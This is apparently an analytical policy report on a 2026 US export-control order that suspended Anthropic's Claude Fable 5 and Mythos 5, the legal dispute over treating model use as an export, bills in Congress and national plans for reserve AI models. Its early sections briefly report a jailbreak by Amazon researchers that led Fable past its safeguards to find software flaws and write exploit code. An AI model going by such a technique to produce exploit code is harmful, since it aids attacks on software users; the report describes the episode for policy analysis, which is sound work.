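A government can stop a developer from serving a model that runs only on the developer's own machines, but it cannot recall a model whose weights are public. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and American users lost access too. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

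### From voluntary review to a licence requirement

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on AI and security, on 2 June. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House had postponed a nearly identical draft in late May, after it had invited AI executives to the signing.

Trump gave his agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for reviewing models before release. Under the Federal Register text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark to decide which models are capable enough at cyber operations to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government up to 30 days of access before they share a covered model with other trusted partners. The May draft had allowed 90 days, and some in the industry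 had wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

Trump added that this part of the order did not authorise a mandatory licence for new models. A contributor to Just Security pointed out that he could not have created one anyway without an existing statute or a new law from Congress. Ten days later the Commerce Department relied on an existing statute.

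On 9 June, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Anyone could use Fable, which had strong safeguards, including smaller AI systems called classifiers that block requests resembling cyberattacks. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive work.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a jailbreak, or a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to the administration, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026).

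At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barring it from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence, including those in the United States and on its own staff. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to News Times (2026). The company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. It switched off both models for everyone that evening and left its older ones running.

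### Two accounts of the jailbreak

David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, gave the fullest public defence of the order. He said that a partner trusted by both sides had demonstrated a jailbreak that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". By his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and it refused. According to the Atlantic Council, an anonymous White House official told Politico that the administration had turned to export controls only after pleading with the company for hours. Officials also worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to a partner with close links to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company.

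Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputes the seriousness of the jailbreak. The company said it had received only verbal evidence and that the technique essentially consisted of asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It argued that recalling models for faults this small would halt nearly all new releases, because no developer can fully prevent jailbreaks. Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks, and all of them could produce the exploit code, including its less capable Claude Haiku 4.5.

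Anthropic had an interest in that result, but outsiders could repeat the test on models already on sale. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders also wrote that the capability was nothing new. The government did not disclose a specific threat, so nobody outside could check its case. Officials still had some reason to worry, because they had seen a safeguard fail on an easy task and could not rule out that the same trick would work on a harder one. Anthropic replied that testers, including the British government's AI Security Institute, had spent thousands of hours on Fable without finding a jailbreak that worked across a wide range of attacks.

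### The return of the models

Lutnick partly eased the restrictions on 26 June. He allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos to more than 100 American institutions and their foreign employees, and restored access for Anthropic's own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he cited "significant progress" in talks with the company. He did not mention Fable and reserved the right to change the licence requirements again, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*.

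The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it said blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that the classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The company promised the government earlier access to important new models, quick reports of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for official testing. Mythos remained restricted to approved organisations.

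The order therefore got the government something. It is hard to say whether a request would have achieved the same, because the two sides disagree about what officials asked for, and how clearly, before 5:21 pm on 12 June.

### How a rule about foreigners stopped service to Americans

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter instead of publishing a rule. Such a letter privately notifies one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction, and it takes effect at once, without public comment. BIS has often used these letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers.

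Lutnick cited two legal grounds. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a BIS regulation that lets the bureau require a licence when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence bodies in countries such as China and Russia.

His letter also covered "deemed exports", which are releases of technology to foreigners inside the United States that the law treats as exports to the person's home country. If using Fable counted as receiving its technology, letting a German student in Boston use it was an export to Germany.

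An AI company may know a customer's email address and payment card, but neither shows citizenship. Business customers are even harder to screen because many connect their own software to a model through an API, a channel for automated requests. If a Chicago accounting firm sent questions from 200 employees through one account, Anthropic could not tell which came from employees on work visas.

Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. It could perhaps have blocked foreign internet addresses and asked everyone else to declare their citizenship, but given the threatened penalties and how little time it had, false declarations would have been a serious risk. Reddie notes in passing that shutting down access may also have served a political purpose.

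### Whether using a model is an export

The legal dispute turns on what Anthropic would have been exporting. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, separates three possible answers.

| What counts as exported | Whom a licence rule would affect | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Foreign staff who handle the weights | Ordinary users never receive them |
| Dangerous answers | Foreign users who obtain such answers | Lutnick did not say which controlled goods the answers would help to make |
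| Any use of the model | Every foreign user | BIS had long treated remote use of software as outside its rules |

Controls fit weights best, because whoever has the weights has the technology. The Biden administration's framework of January 2025 would have controlled some weights, but the Trump administration dropped it. A rule about weights also would not have affected Fable's customers, and it would have shut out foreign engineers whom Anthropic might need to repair its safeguards.

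The theory about answers relies on American export rules' broad definition, which covers information required to develop or use a controlled item, such as certain hacking software. A model's answer might contain such information. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that Lutnick restricted the models themselves, not any kind of answer. Most answers Fable would have given were harmless, and none existed yet.

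Lutnick's letter therefore depended on treating use as an export. In opinions published in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had said that using software on a remote server is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. Those opinions were still on its website in June, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote access, which it appeared to lack.

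The government could reply that access to a model is equivalent to having a copy, because a rival can distil the model from its answers. The Harvard essay compares this with object code, the machine-readable form of a program. A skilled engineer can work backwards from object code to something like the original source code, yet the rules on deemed exports exclude object code. By the same logic, the possibility of distillation should not make every question count as a transfer of technology. This seems right for ordinary customers but less convincing for a company that sends tens of thousands of questions to train a competitor. The government could restrict that company, though, without cutting off every foreigner.

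An exception also covers software that is already widely available to the public. If using Fable counted as receiving it, the exception might have applied, because Anthropic had been providing Fable to the public for three days before the letter arrived.

Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. The government withdrew the restrictions a week later, so a court may never rule on them. In its November rule, BIS claimed power over remote use of chips, which could raise the same legal question again.

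### What was wrong with the method

The best argument for Lutnick's method is its speed. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, by the export lawyer Loveless, describes a fast and sweeping suspension as the conservative choice, because officials stop the possible harm first and settle the technical arguments later. Ordinary rule-making would have been too slow, since BIS took eighteen months to replace Biden's chip rule. A mistaken suspension also does less harm than a successful attack on a power grid, if the suspension is short.

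The order's breadth is harder to defend. The regulation about military intelligence concerns a few named countries, but Lutnick applied it to every foreigner, so a Danish hospital lost access on the same terms as a Chinese spy agency. Britain lost access too, although its institute had helped to test Fable. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic affairs, points out that the shutdown also hurt people who were using the models to find and repair flaws.

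BIS does not publish its is-informed letters, and the public learned the wording of this one only because Bloomberg obtained it. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions, in a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026). They asked what evidence he had, whether other models could do the same things, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted. Another developer could not have learned from this correspondence how to avoid a similar order.

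Without published criteria, outsiders also could not tell whether the government had singled out Anthropic for other reasons. The Pentagon had designated the company a "supply chain risk" earlier in the year, and the two were still in court. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order. Brian Egan, in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, wrote that the Commerce Department could end the speculation by publishing guidance on the threat and the remedy. Two weeks later the government asked OpenAI to limit the release of a new model, which weakens the theory that Anthropic was its only concern, although Anthropic had received an order with penalties attached rather than a request.

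Foreign customers learned that a decision in Washington could end their access overnight. European officials expressed frustration at this new dependence, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). According to contributors to Lawfare, the Japanese company Sakana advertised a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", and the American defence contractor Palantir recommended open-weight models to its customers. Both companies had a commercial interest in promoting alternatives, but the June order strengthened their case.

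### The case for a narrower power

Many critics of the order think the government should be able to block a dangerous model. Anthropic supports such a power if Congress creates it by statute, with a transparent process grounded in technical facts. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for such a power days before the letter, on condition that outside experts assess the model and that the law guard against political favouritism. *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, an article in Transformer by a supporter of AI oversight, condemned the use of export law as the "fastest and least answerable" method available.

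The most specific proposal, published by the Atlantic Council, would let BIS restrict a suspect model only after CAISI, the government's testing centre for frontier models, had examined it and made a written finding. For an emergency order against a widely used product, the government would have to send Congress a written finding of broad, ongoing harm within 48 hours. The order would lapse after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence.

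Under these rules, the relevant committees would have had the government's case by the evening of 14 June, four days before the House members wrote to ask for it. The time limit would not have affected Fable, which returned well before 12 July, but officials would have needed fresh evidence to keep foreign partners waiting for Mythos after that date.

The Atlantic Council recognises a weakness in the proposal. CAISI depends on developers to share their models and test results, and they have a reason to share less if a bad result can lead to a ban. The suggested remedy is to set review thresholds that do not depend on what companies volunteer, which would probably require some compulsory testing. CAISI would also need more money and staff.

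### A voluntary system with a threat behind it

On 26 June, the day Lutnick eased the block on Mythos, OpenAI released GPT-5.6. At the administration's request, it limited access to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said it did not want this to become the "long-term default", according to the risk-intelligence firm RANE (2026). The government approved a general release around 8 July.

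Officials finished the voluntary framework in early August and declined to publish it. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that companies may submit closed models for review under agreed security terms, and that the framework does not restrict open models after release. In October, Conner noted in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that the public still did not know which models the framework covered or whether it prevented developers from sharing them with foreign governments. The sharing question matters to Britain, whose institute tests American models before release.

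*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, calls the result licensing in all but name because the government decides which models to examine, who gets them first and when the public may have them. It argues that developers who might refuse have seen what happened to Anthropic. The argument rests on two cases, and companies can still legally refuse. But OpenAI delayed a major product at the government's request two weeks after the Anthropic order, so the threat probably had some effect.

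Trump added another voluntary arrangement in September, when he signed an accord with the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes it as largely a set of voluntary measures such as safety audits. Trump called the principles "morally binding", according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. A White House group called the SI Force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external auditors.

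### The bills in Congress

Several members of Congress want to write a power to stop AI models into law. The table draws on *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) and *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026).

| Bill | Main power | Other terms | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | The Commerce Secretary could block a release | Government evaluators inside companies; binding safety standards; liability for harm to third parties | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |
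| MONITOR Act | A Commerce regulator would have to approve each advanced model before release | Testing by independent organisations | Proposed by Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | A Commerce regulator could block dangerous models | Independent testing; no binding federal safety standards | Its former Republican co-leader has not joined the new version |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The Homeland Security Department could order a slowdown or shutdown | Companies must be able to switch systems off and report incidents within 15 days | In a House committee since July |
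| Remote Access Security Act | BIS could require licences for foreign remote use of controlled technology | None of the testing in the other bills | Passed by the House in January |

The MONITOR Act would come closest to writing the present arrangement into law. The Remote Access Security Act would do the most to settle the legal dispute over the June order, in the government's favour, but it would not add the safeguards that the critics want.

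The Kill Switch Act might not have covered Fable. It applies only if a system cost more than $100 million in computing power to train and earned its operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Fable was three days old when Lutnick wrote, so the bill would have covered it only if regulators counted all of Anthropic's Claude models as one system.

A new blocking power would also leave the old one in place unless Congress limited it. The Center for American Progress therefore wants disclosure and judicial review whenever the government restricts a model under any law. Amodei gave more detail on 30 November, proposing independent testing, government authority to block unsafe models, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before developers use a powerful new model to build its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

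Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and take control in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the Democratic majorities at 259 to 173 or more in the House and at least 56 to 44 in the Senate. Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. With every member voting, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. The law firm Crowell & Moring sees openings for bipartisan bills but considers their scope and timing uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

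Even if the SAFE AI Act became law, most of its measures would start only after 18 months. If Trump signed it in March 2027, they would begin in September 2028. The emergency powers it would give the Commerce Secretary would start almost at once.

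## Preparing to lose access to foreign models

The bills in Congress would change how Washington restricts a model, but states that depend on US models have no vote on them and have to prepare for losing access themselves. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend a layered strategy: a negotiated guarantee of access, domestic hardware to run models on, open-weight models in reserve, computing capacity shared with other states, and continued training of people. They also want governments to list the loss of a foreign model in their national risk registers and to require operators of critical infrastructure to plan for it.

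### What each layer provides and how it fails

A guarantee of access from the producer state is the only preparation that keeps the best models available. Woodward and Rogoyski compare it to the agreements states make about supplies of energy and arms. The producer state would publish its criteria for restricting a model, consult its partners first, exempt allies, and offer a remedy if it broke the terms. A guarantee costs little money, but Washington may ask for concessions in return, as it did from the United Arab Emirates.

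In a crisis, though, a producer state that believes a model is helping an attacker is unlikely to wait for its allies' opinions. Agreements can also stall in peacetime. Britain and the United States signed a Tech Prosperity Deal during President Trump's state visit, but by July 2026 it was reportedly on hold, according to Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026). A contract with the developer offers even less protection, because the developer must obey its own government. An imperfect guarantee could still help. A week's notice in June would have let customers move their work in an orderly way, and an agreed exemption would have given foreign hospitals a claim to access when Commerce Secretary Lutnick restored it for American institutions.

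Domestic computers and stored open-weight models are useful only together. Storing the models costs almost nothing. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, so a copy takes up a few terabytes. Nearly all the expense is in the machines to run it. Woodward and Rogoyski advise keeping the weights on the state's own disks, because a government can shut down a third-party hosting service as easily as the developer's own.

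This reserve becomes outdated as newer models appear, and it can fail. Thoughtworks' *Sovereign AI addresses the wrong dependency*, a consultancy's blog post, objects that a model trained and hosted at home can still go offline. The remedy is to have several suppliers. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest at least two, preferably from different producer states, as well as an open-weight model. Two cloud companies selling the same model do not count as two suppliers, because both can lose it at once. In June, customers who used Anthropic's models through the big cloud companies lost access when everyone else did.

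Shared computing capacity lets small states train larger models than they could alone, but it helps least right after foreign access is withdrawn, when every member wants the cluster at once. A small state would do better to keep its emergency reserve at home and use the shared cluster for training and testing.

Employing people who can test, adapt and run models costs tens of millions of dollars a year, so Valdria's $100 million over four years is about right. The University of Cambridge's *Navigating AI Sovereignty* (2025) recommends that Britain build its partnerships with foreign companies around knowledge transfer and joint development, as well as access. The staffing layer fails slowly as engineers leave for better jobs, and after a year or two nobody knows whether the reserve still works.

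### Eighteen days without the main model

Suppose Valdria's welfare ministry uses one foreign frontier model for five kinds of work. At 5 pm on a Friday, the developer warns that access will end at 6:30, which is more warning than Anthropic's customers had in June. The model returns 18 days later, on a Tuesday evening, so the ministry goes without it for 12 working days.

| Task | Tasks a day | Staff hours normally saved a day | During the withdrawal | Staff hours still saved |
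|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering claimants' questions | 24,000 | 2,400 | Reserve model | 2,400 |
| Drafting letters | 12,000 | 3,000 | A second foreign model | 3,000 |
| Summarising medical evidence | 6,000 | 3,000 | Reserve model, with staff checking every summary | 1,500 |
| Translating letters | 3,000 | 1,500 | Valdria's national-language model | 1,500 |
| Repairing payment software | 200 | 2,000 | Stops | 0 |

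The reserve is an open-weight model on Valdrian machines. It can answer questions about forms and payment dates as well as the main model. Medical summaries are riskier, so caseworkers compare each one with the file, which halves the time saved. A model from another American developer, which Washington has not restricted, writes the letters. If Washington restricted that developer too, staff would use templates. The software repairs stop because they need an AI agent to work through the code for hours, and a wrong change by a weaker model could halt benefit payments.

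The ministry keeps 45,000 of its 45,200 daily tasks (99.6%), but only 8,400 of the 11,900 staff hours the model saved each day (about 71%). By the end, it also has a backlog of 2,400 repairs, some of them to security flaws. Reporting only the share of tasks kept would make the ministry look almost unaffected.

Even this result depends on work done long before the Friday. The ministry's programs must send their requests through a single internal gateway, so that an engineer can redirect them by changing one setting. Staff must have rewritten the instructions for the reserve model, since instructions tuned for one model often work badly on another. Lawyers must have approved the second developer, because the letters contain names and addresses. The machines must have passed a test at Monday morning's load, with every other ministry switching over too. Valdria's 40 to 60 copies of a model like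 Kimi K3 serve the whole state, so the cabinet must have decided who gets priority. The ministry should test the main model again before moving back, because it may return with stricter safeguards, as Fable did.

Three measurements would show whether the ministry is ready, and it can take them all in an unannounced drill:

- **Time to switch** runs from the warning to the first correct answer from the reserve. According to Thoughtworks, one team that had relied almost entirely on Fable for coding moved to another product within hours in June. A ministry that still needed legal approval could not do that.
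- **Share of work kept** should appear both as a number of tasks and in staff hours.
- **Loss of quality** requires caseworkers to mark both models' answers to the same past cases without knowing which model wrote which. If the main model gets 2% of medical summaries wrong and the reserve 5%, the ministry will produce 180 more faulty summaries a day for staff to catch. A test on 100 cases would show about two errors against five, which could easily be chance, so the ministry needs at least 500.

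Few governments require any of this. ITPro's *A big tech taskforce has unveiled a blueprint for UK AI leadership* reports that a British industry taskforce wants the Cabinet Office to require fallbacks for public services that rely on hosted frontier models, starting with healthcare. Executives at Microsoft, Cisco and BT back the proposal, and their companies could sell some of the fallbacks. Woodward and Rogoyski note that a US presidential memorandum of June 2026 similarly directs national-security agencies to use models from diverse suppliers and keep operational control of their systems.

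The reserve and the national-language model together save 5,400 staff hours a day, or 64,800 over the 12 working days. At $40 an hour, that is worth about $2.6 million. Valdria's machines cost $120 million, so saved office time alone would not justify them even if 20 ministries were in the same position. The case for the machines rests on services that cannot stop, such as emergency dispatch, on the risk of a much longer withdrawal, and on the ordinary work they do in the meantime. The June order may prove an aberration, as some critics of sovereign AI argue, but Woodward and Rogoyski reply that governments tend to reuse a power once they have demonstrated it.

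### National programmes for home-made models

Several governments want to go further than storing other countries' models and have paid developers to make their own.

Britain's Sovereign AI Unit, set up in 2025, has a fund of up to £500 million. In an April speech as technology secretary, *Tech Secretary launches Sovereign AI*, Kendall (2026) promised that an independent committee would choose the investments "at the speed of VC". Start-ups that the unit backs get free time on the national supercomputers and visa decisions within one working day. By the time of the speech, the unit had made two direct investments and secured the first option to invest in the next funding rounds of five more companies.

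One of the companies it supports, Cosine, is developing Lumen Sovereign, which it calls Britain's first sovereign frontier model. The £500 million covers the whole fund, and Lumen receives computing time. Blackman's *UK pumps money into sovereign AI* puts its allowance at 500,000 hours on an Nvidia H100. Isambard-AI, the Bristol supercomputer that will train the model, has 5,400 chips. If each does about as much work as an H100, the allowance would occupy the full machine for less than four days. The far larger American site Colossus 2 could supply it in under an hour.

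An allowance of that size suits a specialised model better than a rival to Fable. Cosine wants Lumen to handle coding, security testing, legal documents and checks on suspicious bank transactions, all inside customers' buildings. Banks, defence companies and BT have signed up to help design it. Tech.eu's *Cosine secures industry backing for Britain’s first sovereign frontier model* (2026) reports that Cosine is not adapting an existing open-source model to make Lumen, while a statement that Blackman quotes describes further training "rather than pre-training from scratch". Both can be true if Cosine is starting from its own model. The company aimed to have Lumen ready by the end of 2026, and in late October a business partner writing in techUK's *Sovereign AI for Central Government* still described it as in development.

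South Korea has a stricter rule about origins. The five teams competing in the foundation-model project it launched in June 2025 had to train their models from scratch. In January 2026 the science ministry dropped Naver, an early favourite, for building on foreign models, according to The Korea Herald's *LG, SKT, Upstage advance in Korea’s sovereign AI project*. The rule builds know-how at home but adds little security of supply, because nobody can withdraw a copy of a foreign model that a domestic team has adapted.

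Three teams remain, led by LG, SK Telecom and the start-up Upstage. Each gets about 1,000 Nvidia B200 accelerators for the second half of 2026. Renting them costs about 40 billion won ($30 million) per team, according to 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침*. The ministry will choose two finalists in February 2027.

The original target was 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. Officials have since acknowledged that those models have improved, particularly since Anthropic's Mythos appeared, and they now plan a second, much larger project to start in March 2027. Nam (2026) reports in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* that the state would invest 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) in exchange for shares, and companies would have to match it. Most of the money would provide 10,000 of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin accelerators, which is under 2%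 of the number of accelerators in Colossus 2, though each Vera Rubin is faster.

Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung called it unrealistic to compete on equal terms with American companies and hopes instead to come close to China's best open models, according to 안 (2026), in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진*. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University warned that "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different" and asked the government to define its goal, Lee (2026) reports in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*. On 2 December the National Assembly passed a 2027 budget with 4.6 trillion won for accelerators, data and training people, according to The Korea Times' *Science ministry's budget set at $22.5 bil. next year* (2026).

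India has a different aim. Its government supports models such as Sarvam's, which are trained on Indian languages and already used by health and education services. *Rethinking Sovereign AI as Strategy* (Shrivastava, 2026) describes this as control at the boundary between citizens and the state. India can achieve that without matching frontier models.

### How far the Korean models trail

South Korea offers the clearest comparison with frontier models because an outside firm, Artificial Analysis, scores Korean models on a general index. The scores for 2 December come from *韩国政府宣称自研 AI 达海外付费服务九成性能，实测却与前沿模型最高差 58 分*, an article on the Chinese technology site ITHome that relays a Korean report.

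| Model | Developer | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic, United States | 66 |
| Ergo (open-weight) | Amazon, United States | 38 |
| Solar Pro 4 | Upstage, South Korea | 14 |
| Mi:dm K 3.0 Pro | KT, South Korea | 11 |
| A.X K2 | SK Telecom, South Korea | 9 |
| K-EXAONE | LG, South Korea | 8 |

Read literally, the 95% target would require a score of about 63. These figures are not comparable with those from August, when A.X K2 scored 35, because Artificial Analysis has since moved to a new version of the index. The best Korean model in August, from the start-up Motif, scored 47 and ranked tenth in the world. The ministry eliminated it anyway because it did less well on usability, and it is missing from the new ranking.

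LG reports better results from its own tests. *LG AI 'K-엑사원 2.0', 中 딥시크 따라잡았다...한국형 소버린 AI도 성장중* (이, 2026) reports that LG's November model, K-EXAONE 2.5, narrowly beat a lighter DeepSeek model on three of four published measures and scored 59 on a programming test, against 64 for the Chinese GLM-5.3. The score of 8 may belong to an earlier LG model. Even on LG's figures, K-EXAONE 2.5 trails a Chinese model that any government can download.

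### Weaker models and Chinese reserves

Home-made models lag behind the best ones, which supports the objection that they are a poor defence. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (2026) argues that countries which are slow to deploy AI will lose influence over events at home and abroad, so going without the best systems itself weakens sovereignty. Woodward and Rogoyski partly agree. They think weaker models can sort security logs, rank software patches and review code, but that a lasting gap between attackers' and defenders' models would add to the attackers' advantage.

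A government can avoid much of the cost by using the best foreign model every day and keeping the weaker one in reserve. Britain's Council for Science and Technology similarly advised ministers in October to maintain access to the most advanced systems while exploring a publicly governed British model, according to Cyprus Mail's *UK urged to build domestic tech capabilities or lose AI sovereignty* (2026).

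South Korea is about to do the reverse for a public service. On 15 December three groups of companies will launch free AI services for everyone. ITHome reports that at least half of each group's use must run on its own Korean-trained models and another 30% on other Korean companies' models. The government will not subsidise the use of foreign models. It says the services reach 90% of the performance of paid foreign ones but has not explained how it measured this. Korean developers will gain users and feedback, which may improve their models, but citizens will use the weaker models every day, not just during a withdrawal.

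If a state instead stores an open-weight model as a reserve, the best candidate may be Chinese. George Williamson, who heads Britain's Alan Turing Institute, told the Guardian that dependence on Chinese systems is a risk because they may not reflect the country's values, according to UA.News' *ATI head Williamson urges Britain to develop its own AI*. The United States may also object to the reserve. In July 2026 it was reported to be considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that if Washington also told its allies which models they could use, both the main model and the reserve would depend on the same government.

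Their answer is to distinguish a service that a Chinese company operates from a copy of the model that a state runs itself. The Little Tech Association, which wrote to the White House in July on behalf of 179 founders and companies, made the same distinction and asked for tighter security rules only where a foreign adversary keeps some control. Beijing could not see what officials typed into a copy on an isolated Valdrian machine. The copy might still contain political bias or hidden flaws, so Valdria would have to test it for both.

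Valdria could also store a second reserve from another country, such as Amazon's Ergo, which scores well above the Korean models. The extra disks would cost little. Most of the expense would come from writing and testing a second set of instructions for every task.

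## Checking whether a consultation changed the policy

Governments that consult the public usually say afterwards that they listened. In his foreword to Canada's AI strategy, minister Evan Solomon called it "exactly the pragmatic and prudent approach Canadians told us they wanted". Outsiders can test such a claim because governments often publish the plan and the submissions, or at least a summary of them.

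### Four steps

The first step is to list what respondents asked for, phrased as requests that an official could carry out or refuse. "Support open models" is too vague, because almost any plan will praise them somewhere. IFP, the think tank that sorted the American submissions, made two requests that are easy to check. It wanted federal agencies to offer prizes for new American open models and the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) to host such models free of charge.

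The checker then looks for matching text in the plan and compares the verbs, because an instruction to "explore" an idea commits an agency to much less than an instruction to fund it.

The next question is whether the government already held the view. Earlier orders, budgets and speeches can help answer it, as can the consultation itself. Canadian officials listed stronger sovereign infrastructure among their focus areas before anyone had replied, so its appearance in the strategy is weak evidence that the replies influenced the policy.

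Last, the checker looks for the item in an order, budget, rule or law. IAPP notes that the AI Action Plan has no force of law and no direct authority over federal agencies. The White House issued three executive orders alongside it, which do bind agencies, on "woke AI" in government, permits for data centres and exports of American AI technology. Companies that had asked for faster permits therefore got a stronger commitment that day than those whose requests appeared only in the plan.

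### Agreement without influence

These steps show whether a government adopted a request, but not whether it did so because somebody asked. A company may have made the same point to officials in private. Respondents may also have read the president's order and asked for what they expected to get. Tran and colleagues cite the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, who argues that a rule can match one group's preferences without that alone establishing capture, and the same caution applies to any claim of influence.

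For example, IFP proposed speeding up environmental permits by having agencies adopt one another's "categorical exclusions", which exempt certain kinds of project from full environmental review, and by having developers build on federal land. Both ideas are in the Action Plan. But a 2023 law already allowed agencies to borrow exclusions, so many permitting lawyers could have suggested the first idea. Trump had also begun to loosen environmental reviews before the plan appeared.

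The plan includes the faster permits but omits the security conditions that IFP attached to them. Its main security requirement for data centres concerns foreign components, and it leaves model protection to collaboration with developers. A checker who recorded only that faster permits were adopted would miss that the plan left out half of IFP's proposal.

The evidence of influence is stronger when officials abandon a position they had taken in public, or adopt an unusual detail that only one respondent proposed. A published draft, like Colombia's, helps even more because outsiders can compare it with the final text. The White House asked for ideas before publishing any text, so outsiders cannot compare its plan with what officials would have written without the consultation.

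### The American comments and the Action Plan

IAPP compared the 28-page plan with the 755 comments from organisations. It separated the actions that matched major trends in the comments from those that seemed to come mainly from the administration's own priorities.

Organisations got much of what they wanted on AI literacy, data centres and energy, and cooperation between government and business. Carnegie Mellon University had asked for AI to be taught across disciplines, and Amazon and Google had stressed retraining. The plan directs several departments to prioritise AI skills in their education and workforce funding. However, Trump had already signed two orders on AI education and skilled trades in April 2025, a month after the comment period closed. The comments might have influenced those orders, but a month is a short time to read 10,000 submissions and draft a policy.

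Many organisations also wanted to keep the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Under the plan, the framework stays, but the institute must remove its references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Only a few organisations had made "woke AI" a priority.

IAPP found that the plan went further than the comments did on chip manufacturing, export controls and the Defense Department's role. This is true of comments from organisations in general, but less so of those from the think tanks that had asked for stronger export controls.

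The plan omits three common requests: guidance on copyright, a federal privacy law and safeguards for high-risk uses of AI. Copyright was the main subject of the individual letters, and officials had a view on it that they kept out of the document. Trump said in his speech launching the plan that copyright enforcement should not hold back innovation. The omission of a privacy law is weaker evidence that officials ignored the public, because the plan contains no legislative priorities. A checker should ask whether that kind of document could have included a request before recording it as ignored.

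IAPP describes themes without giving a count for each, so readers cannot tell how often a request it calls "common" was made. Its comparison also stops in July 2025.

### Three requests, from submission to late 2026

IFP and the joint submission on immigration had asked for faster visas and green cards for top researchers, but the plan contains no visa or immigration measure. In the text that AGORA reproduces, officials are to recruit leading AI researchers to federal agencies and lend specialists between agencies. Most of the other passages on workers concern AI skills and trades such as electrical work. The passages closest to the subject of foreign researchers are about risk, and call for protection against insider threats at AI companies and safeguards on technology in higher education.

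The government left the request out of its plan and then moved in the opposite direction. Two months later, Trump imposed a $100,000 payment for new H-1B workers, and in 2026 his administration proposed a second fee.

**Location checks on exported chips.** The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy had asked for a feasibility study and a trial chip registry. IFP wanted easier exports for chips with security features such as geolocation, and federal research to make those features reliable. The plan tells the Commerce Department, the White House science office and the National Security Council to work with industry to "explore" location verification on advanced chips. It also calls for closer monitoring in countries where smugglers are likely to divert chips, especially those without an American export control officer.

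The institute therefore got nearly all of the study it requested but no registry, and IFP did not get its exemption. The government has since relied mainly on other tools, such as the conditions on H200 sales and the customer checks in the November 2026 rule.

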